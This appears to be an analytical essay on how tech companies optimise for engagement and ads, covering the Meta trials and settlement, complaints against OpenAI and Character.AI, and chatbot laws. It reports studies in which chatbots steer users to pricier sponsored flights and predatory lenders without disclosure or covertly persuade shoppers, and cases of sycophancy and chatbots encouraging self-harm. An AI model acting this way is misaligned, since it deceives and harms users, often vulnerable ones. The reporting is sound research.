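OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025. In its announcement, the company did not specify how long a session had to last before a reminder appeared or give figures on how many people stopped. The reminders appear mid-session, when people seem harder to interrupt than before they open an app. OpenAI could show whether the reminders get people to stop by withholding them from a random group and publishing the difference between the groups.

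OpenAI's evidence on advertising is similarly thin. The company said in March that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads, as Babu (2026) reported in *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*. Without the metrics, outsiders cannot tell what would have counted as an impact. People may also leave ads on the screen because they have stopped noticing them.

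Changes that reduce engagement are more convincing. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. In January 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that showing fewer viral videos, among other changes, had cut time spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. Companies do sometimes accept less use, then, but these three were under pressure: OpenAI from public ridicule, Character.AI from lawsuits by bereaved families, and Facebook from over a year of heavy criticism. I know of no large company that made a comparable cut without such pressure.

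### Chatbots with a sponsor

If a company did let advertisers influence answers, the chatbot would have to choose between the sponsor and the user. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in this position. Each model played a booking assistant whose instructions encouraged it to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

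Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight over half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended it to customers who seemed well off in 64 per cent of cases and to those who seemed poor in 49 per cent.

The researchers then varied the customer's wealth and the airline's commission, which was 1, 10 or 20 per cent of the fare. Most models took some account of the customer's wealth but responded less consistently to the size of the commission. This looks more like compliance with a hint than an attempt to maximise the company's profit, though such compliance still leaves the customer worse off.

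In another test, the customer had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. The models often brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 90 per cent of cases when it reasoned first. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never disclosed it, even though it was among the models least willing to recommend the more expensive flight in the first test.

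The worst results were for people in financial trouble. GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory sponsored lender in 71 per cent of cases. When Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests in *Just Ask for a Table*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials. Ten openly available models did so in 96 per cent of trials.

Maier and colleagues also found a remedy for the flight problem. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent across the ten open models, and from 53 per cent to zero across the two from OpenAI. The models could evidently compare the flights. But a customer has to suspect a problem before asking for a table, and someone desperate for a loan may not think to ask.

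The exact rates deserve some caution. Maier and colleagues made three small errors in their first attempt at the replication, and each one shifted a result by tens of percentage points. Wu and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released newer ones. Most importantly, the researchers put the sponsor's interest into the model's instructions, which OpenAI says it does not do in ChatGPT. The tests apply more directly to chatbots that shops and travel sites run themselves, and perhaps to Sponsored Agents.

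### What a persuasive chatbot does to shoppers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect on people. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored", so anyone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

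| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

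Placing sponsored books first made little difference to how often people chose them, but persuasion in the conversation nearly tripled that rate compared with search. The labels and warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. OpenAI's rule that ads must stay out of answers therefore matters much more than its rule about labels.

It is less clear that the shoppers lost anything. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, and people the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 per cent fewer of all participants in the persuasion groups wanted to keep theirs. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were presumably no worse than the rest. A real sponsor may pay for promotion because its product is more expensive or harder to sell, as in the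 flight tests. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that none of these studies uses the product a model selects to measure how much the buyer benefits.

### Can customers keep companies honest?

OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' goals, because people who get real help will want to subscribe for a long time. Competition strengthens this argument, since anyone can open a rival chatbot in seconds, and 문 attributes ChatGPT's slower growth to Google and Anthropic. A law firm that pays for an assistant wants its lawyers to finish sooner, and it will notice if they don't. Customers who pay by use can also see what each extra step costs them. I think the argument is largely right for paid work of this kind.

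However, competition protects users only if they notice what is wrong. Fewer than a quarter of the people whom Salvi's chatbots tried to persuade reported any bias. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of ads written into chatbot replies, found that the instruction to include ads lowered performance on some standard tests by only about 2 per cent. A customer comparing the quality of two chatbots' work could easily miss a difference that small. Competition may therefore remove crude methods, such as pleading with users who say goodbye, but leave subtle ones in place.

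Customers can also push a company towards a product that is worse for some of them, as the people who campaigned for GPT-4o may have done. Strong demand is uncertain evidence of benefit, because in the UK AI Security Institute's trials, people grew attached to relationship-seeking chatbots but liked them less over time. Still, the campaigners knew which model they liked, and a company that ignored them would look paternalistic.

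A company can also change its promises more easily than its need for money. Salvi and colleagues point out that the industry moved into chat advertising after describing it as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls for regular independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimise ads and those who work on the model's behaviour. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently check whether advertising revenue plays any part in the company's choice between two versions of ChatGPT. An audit could also repeat the flight and loan tests on the products people use, and customers could then compare chatbots on how well they serve users' interests as well as on price.

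## What internal documents and court cases show about intent

A court can learn more about a company than an outside auditor usually can, because it can order the company to hand over records and make its executives testify under oath. This happened in 2026 in three American trials over how Meta treats young people on Instagram and Facebook.

Court records differ in how much they prove. A complaint contains one side's claims and the quotations its lawyers chose to support them. Companies sometimes settle claims they believe are false because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing. A civil jury decides facts, but usually only whether a claim is more likely true than not, and it answers set questions without giving reasons. A judge who decides a case without a jury explains the findings in writing, so readers can check them against the evidence. A higher court can overturn a verdict or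 a judge's ruling.

How much an internal document shows about a company's intent depends a good deal on its date, author and purpose. A slide may describe the chief executive's plan or a junior researcher's opinion.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in the first trial was a 20-year-old Californian known as Kaley, who began using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. She testified that she was on social media "all day long" as a child and that this worsened her depression and her distress about her looks. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

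On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It decided that they knew, or should have known, that their platforms were likely to be dangerous for minors, that they failed to warn adequately, and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. According to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), two of the twelve jurors consistently disagreed, but only nine had to agree.

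The punitive award rested on a finding that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". Under Californian law, malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so jurors could find this without believing that anyone meant to harm children. This legal standard resembles the weaker standard of manipulation that some philosophers hold, under which recklessness about the means is enough.

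The companies mainly disputed causation. They pointed to medical records describing abuse at home, and Meta said none of Kaley's therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube compared itself to television and said she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its feed of short videos. Kaley's lawyers did not have to prove that social media was the only cause, or even the main one. Nobody can know how she would have fared without the apps, and the verdict in her case is poor evidence about the average teenager.

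Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the jury that keeping young people safe had always been a priority. He also asked why people would keep using a product if they felt they were having a bad experience, as Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reported. This is the revealed-preference defence again, and it is a reasonable reply to the claim that Instagram is worthless. But in Allcott's and Bursztyn's experiments, many people used social media more than they wanted to, or stayed only because everyone else did.

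Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that people can use the app too much but distinguished this from clinical addiction. Zuckerberg also disputed the word "addictive" in a recorded interview for the New Mexico trial. "That's not what we're trying to do with the products," he said, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

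Kaley's case was a test case, meant to help both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. Los Angeles has not had a second verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reported that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen also settled. Another trial had reached jury selection when Meta settled with the one plaintiff still suing it at the end of October. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap settled on 2 November, ending the trial.

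### What Meta's staff wrote

Kaley's lawyers showed the jury a Meta document with the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. Michigan Public's report gives no date or author for either document. The first is fairly direct evidence that somebody at Meta wanted to recruit children early. The second shows that staff had retention figures for children below Instagram's minimum age of 13.

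The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) gives dates for several other documents.

| Date | Document | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Internal report, as witnesses described it | Autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications called "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | Internal test of recommendations | Teenagers made up 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" |
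| May 2020 | "Teen Fundamentals" presentation | A diagram leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent |
| August 2022 | "Late Night Use" presentation | 18.3 per cent of teenagers using Instagram in a week showed signs of problematic use |
| June 2023 | "Youth Well-being" presentation | A note that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms" |

The 2020 presentation reveals the most about what Meta was trying to do. It states that likes, comments and notifications encourage teenagers to keep coming back. It also states that novelty and reward drive teenagers' decisions, and that this makes them "very vulnerable" because the part of the brain that imposes limits is still developing. After this presentation, Meta could hardly claim not to know why its notifications worked on teenagers. But the presentation is not an instruction to exploit them, and a company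 with teenage users ought to study how they think.

Meta itself put into evidence the 2022 study of late-night use, in which researchers estimated that 7.4 per cent of teenagers used Instagram at hours when they would otherwise probably have been asleep. From then on, Meta knew that its app was probably keeping some teenagers awake. Meta deserves some credit for studying this harm, because a company that never does so creates no internal research for plaintiffs to use against it. Punishing companies only for the harms they find would discourage them from doing such research.

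In the 2019 test, the optimised objective clearly differed from the intention. Nobody at Meta wanted to introduce children to people who would abuse them, but the recommender offered users more accounts like those they already followed, including to adults who followed children. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the product was good at connecting people with their interests, even when the interest was little girls.

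### New Mexico's jury and judge

New Mexico's case against Meta had two stages, which news reports often conflate. In the first, a jury found on 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about the safety of its platforms. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used them if they had been. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, a total of $375 million. The verdict concerns what Meta told the public and gives little evidence of why it built the features.

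Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard evidence without a jury in May and ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as clean air. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a factory, arguing that a court could order it to clean up its pollution but not to shut down. The judge accepted the comparison and treated psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

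He found that Meta "knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. He relied partly on Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, who testified that developers set the algorithms' goals and could choose others. Meta could ask people more often what they value, or judge a change by its long-term effects. Narayanan had found that Meta commonly ran very short experiments. A company that looks only at such results can mistake a longer visit for a better one, as in Kleinberg's model.

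The judge's finding on causation is more open to dispute. The state's expert Zachary Ward used a 2023 survey of New Mexico schoolchildren and earlier medical research to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Three experts for Meta testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such problems. The judge thought their approach was too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together.

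A survey taken at one moment can't easily show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more. Ward adjusted for other influences, but only those the survey recorded. His estimate also covers all social media, not just Instagram and Facebook. The judge cited a national study in which 73 per cent of teenagers used YouTube daily and 57 per cent used TikTok, compared with 50 per cent for Instagram and 20 per cent for Facebook. School staff nevertheless told the judge that Instagram caused them the most trouble. He had to rule on the evidence available and couldn't wait for a better study. I find the ruling much more convincing on what Meta optimised than on how much harm it did.

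The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. For users under 18 in New Mexico, he also ordered Meta to limit use to 90 hours a month, hide like counts and restrict AI chatbots. He did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, the features at the centre of most claims about addictive design. His reason was that Meta's competitors use them too, so restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta said it would appeal.

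In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty, which the company also plans to appeal. That case concerned what Facebook told users about privacy and hate speech, so it provides no evidence about whether Meta designed its products to hold attention.

### What Meta agreed to change

A federal trial of claims against Meta by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began in Oakland on 18 August. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas announced a separate agreement for more than $1 billion, which brought the total to about $18 billion. Only Florida and New Mexico joined neither agreement. Tennessee, which had sued Meta in its own courts, joined the larger settlement. Reuters' *What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) put Tennessee's share at $739 million.

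Meta has guaranteed about $12.7 billion over ten years (Meta, 2026). It will pay another $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay matching amounts. Even the full $18 billion comes to $1.8 billion a year, or 0.9 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

Meta did not admit wrongdoing. The agreement also does not set a legal standard for other places or end claims by individuals and schools, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. The size of the payment is clearer evidence that Meta feared the trial than of why it did. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. If that figure were realistic, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of losing would be worth $14 billion. However, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that legal experts thought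 so large a penalty unlikely or impossible.

The agreement, which needed court approval, treats the disputed features quite differently:

| What changes for users under 18 | Setting at the start | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time on Instagram and Facebook combined | Two-hour limit | A parent |
| Use between midnight and 6 a.m. | Blocked | A parent |
| Autoplay | On | The teenager or a parent |
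| Personalised feed | On | The teenager or a parent |

Most people leave default settings alone, so the time limit and night block will probably matter more than the choice to turn off autoplay. Meta will remind teenagers that they can have a feed without personalised recommendations, which should help a little. It will also mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts by default and interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when their use for the day reaches 60 and 90 minutes. The interruptions get longer and more prominent, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026).

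Direct messages are exempt from the time limit, the night block and the school-hours restrictions. This lets teenagers reach friends and family, but also allows some late-night use. Teenagers can also move to another app, which is why Meta wants its rivals to join. If the rivals do, the limit will fall to an hour a day for each app and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Otherwise, Meta has committed to the time limit and night block for only five years, although most of the other terms last ten.

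An independent auditor will check compliance and report to the states. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation. If the data cover teenagers' sleep and well-being before and after the limits begin, researchers could learn more from them than from several more trials, though users who consent may not be typical.

### The complaints against OpenAI and Character.AI

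No comparable verdict exists for chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight states used the same outside lawyers and that their complaints share long identical passages. The eight complaints should therefore not count as independent investigations.

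The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when it had reason to know otherwise. Their examples include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and support for delusions. They also cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human feelings as evidence that the company works to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

The flattery is well documented, but the claim that it was meant to make people dependent is an inference about motive. The GPT-4o update partly supports that claim, because OpenAI released a flattering version that users preferred even though its testers were uneasy about it. But the published accounts do not show that anyone set out to make people dependent. OpenAI says publicly that it does not optimise for time spent and that it wants people to return because ChatGPT is useful.

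Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions to win users' trust and "further engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Texas Tribune's request for comment. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, is funding the Texas attorney general's Senate campaign. Musk's funding is a reason to read the complaint carefully, but it doesn't make the allegations false.

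Kentucky's case against Character.AI includes more direct evidence. The state sued in January 2026, and in October it revealed passages that had been blacked out. These passages quote chats from 2025 in which characters insulted a user worried about their weight, told them to starve themselves, and encouraged another user's thoughts of self-harm. They also quote an email from March 2025 in which a user reported a chatbot's abuse to the company's help centre.

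If the quotations are accurate, they show what the software wrote and that at least one user had warned the company. They are weak evidence of a plan to keep people talking, since insulting people is an unlikely way to do that. The circumstances of the chats are unclear, and the complaint states that some of the users were children but does not give any ages. Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added crisis tools. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not.

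A judge or jury may eventually see documents about what these companies measured and why. The most useful would be records of A/B tests in which one version of a chatbot kept users talking longer and another was better for them, along with the messages in which staff chose between the two.

### Can a court regulate design without regulating speech?

American technology companies have two general defences against such suits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prohibits treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The First Amendment protects speech, which can include a company's decisions about what to publish.

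The plaintiffs argue that Section 230 does not bar their claims because they are suing over design. Suppose Maria stays up until 3 a.m. watching videos that strangers made. If she sues over a harmful video, she is asking the platform to be a better publisher. But she could sue because the app gave her no natural place to stop, and the company could add one without removing any videos.

Courts have increasingly accepted this distinction between a product's design and the content it carries. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and had allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. In 2025, Nevada's supreme court allowed a claim against TikTok over addictive features. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not automatically protect companies from claims about how they design their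 products. The Los Angeles jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts Kaley saw. Judge Biedscheid relied on some of the earlier cases when he rejected Meta's defence.

Critics of these rulings argue that design and content can't really be separated, because an endless feed only keeps people awake if it shows posts they want to see. They have a point, since Kaley's distress about her looks presumably had something to do with the pictures she saw. The distinction works well for autoplay and notifications sent at night, which a company can change without choosing between posts, but less well for a recommender, which chooses the posts.

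In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's algorithm was the company's own expressive activity, so Section 230, which covers other people's content, did not protect it. But if a ranking is the company's own expression, the company has a better claim that the First Amendment protects it. The Supreme Court suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing and arranging posts can be protected speech, but left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. A feed ranked purely on predicted engagement might be one of those, while a company has a stronger claim to protection for a feed that also applies its rules about acceptable posts.

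In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld most of a California law on personalised feeds for minors but blocked its rule on hiding like counts. Meta then agreed in the settlement to hide like counts by default. Because a company can agree to a restriction that a legislature may not be able to impose, settlements are a useful way to change products, even though they prove little.

Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies. Whether those replies count as protected speech is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a mother's suit over her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech and let the suit continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

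### Laws that look at effects

European law puts less weight on a company's intent. The Commission brought its case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their design. In February it provisionally found that TikTok had failed to do this. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before a final decision. The Commission said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night. It suggested gradually disabling infinite scroll and adding effective breaks. If it confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

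The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban applies when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
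- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a significantly harmful way. Under the law's introductory text, a company need not have intended the harm. This makes it easier to apply the law to software that learns a tactic nobody planned, though the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument. The harm requirement is the larger obstacle. A companion app's hint that keeps someone for another minute and a half would hardly meet it, but a chatbot that persuaded a vulnerable person to resume taking drugs, as Williams and colleagues' model tried to do with simulated users, plausibly would. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

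American states are regulating chatbots faster than feeds. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature. The study raises concerns about flattery, human-like design, techniques that prolong conversations and weak ways of ending them. It finds little evidence yet that any of these causes harm across the population, but recommends legislation because some individual harms are extreme and social media companies' voluntary promises have mostly failed. It also recommends that companies disclose more so that researchers can find out whether the rules work.

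The early laws place fairly few requirements on design. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not human. California requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, for users it knows are minors. Both states also require a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. An earlier draft of California's law would have restricted unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed that part.

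Washington's 2026 law, which takes effect in January 2027, goes further for minors. It requires companies to take reasonable measures against techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as simulating loneliness or guilt when a young user wants to end the conversation. Regulators could check for such replies without internal documents by saying goodbye to a companion app 200 times and reading its responses, as De Freitas and colleagues did.
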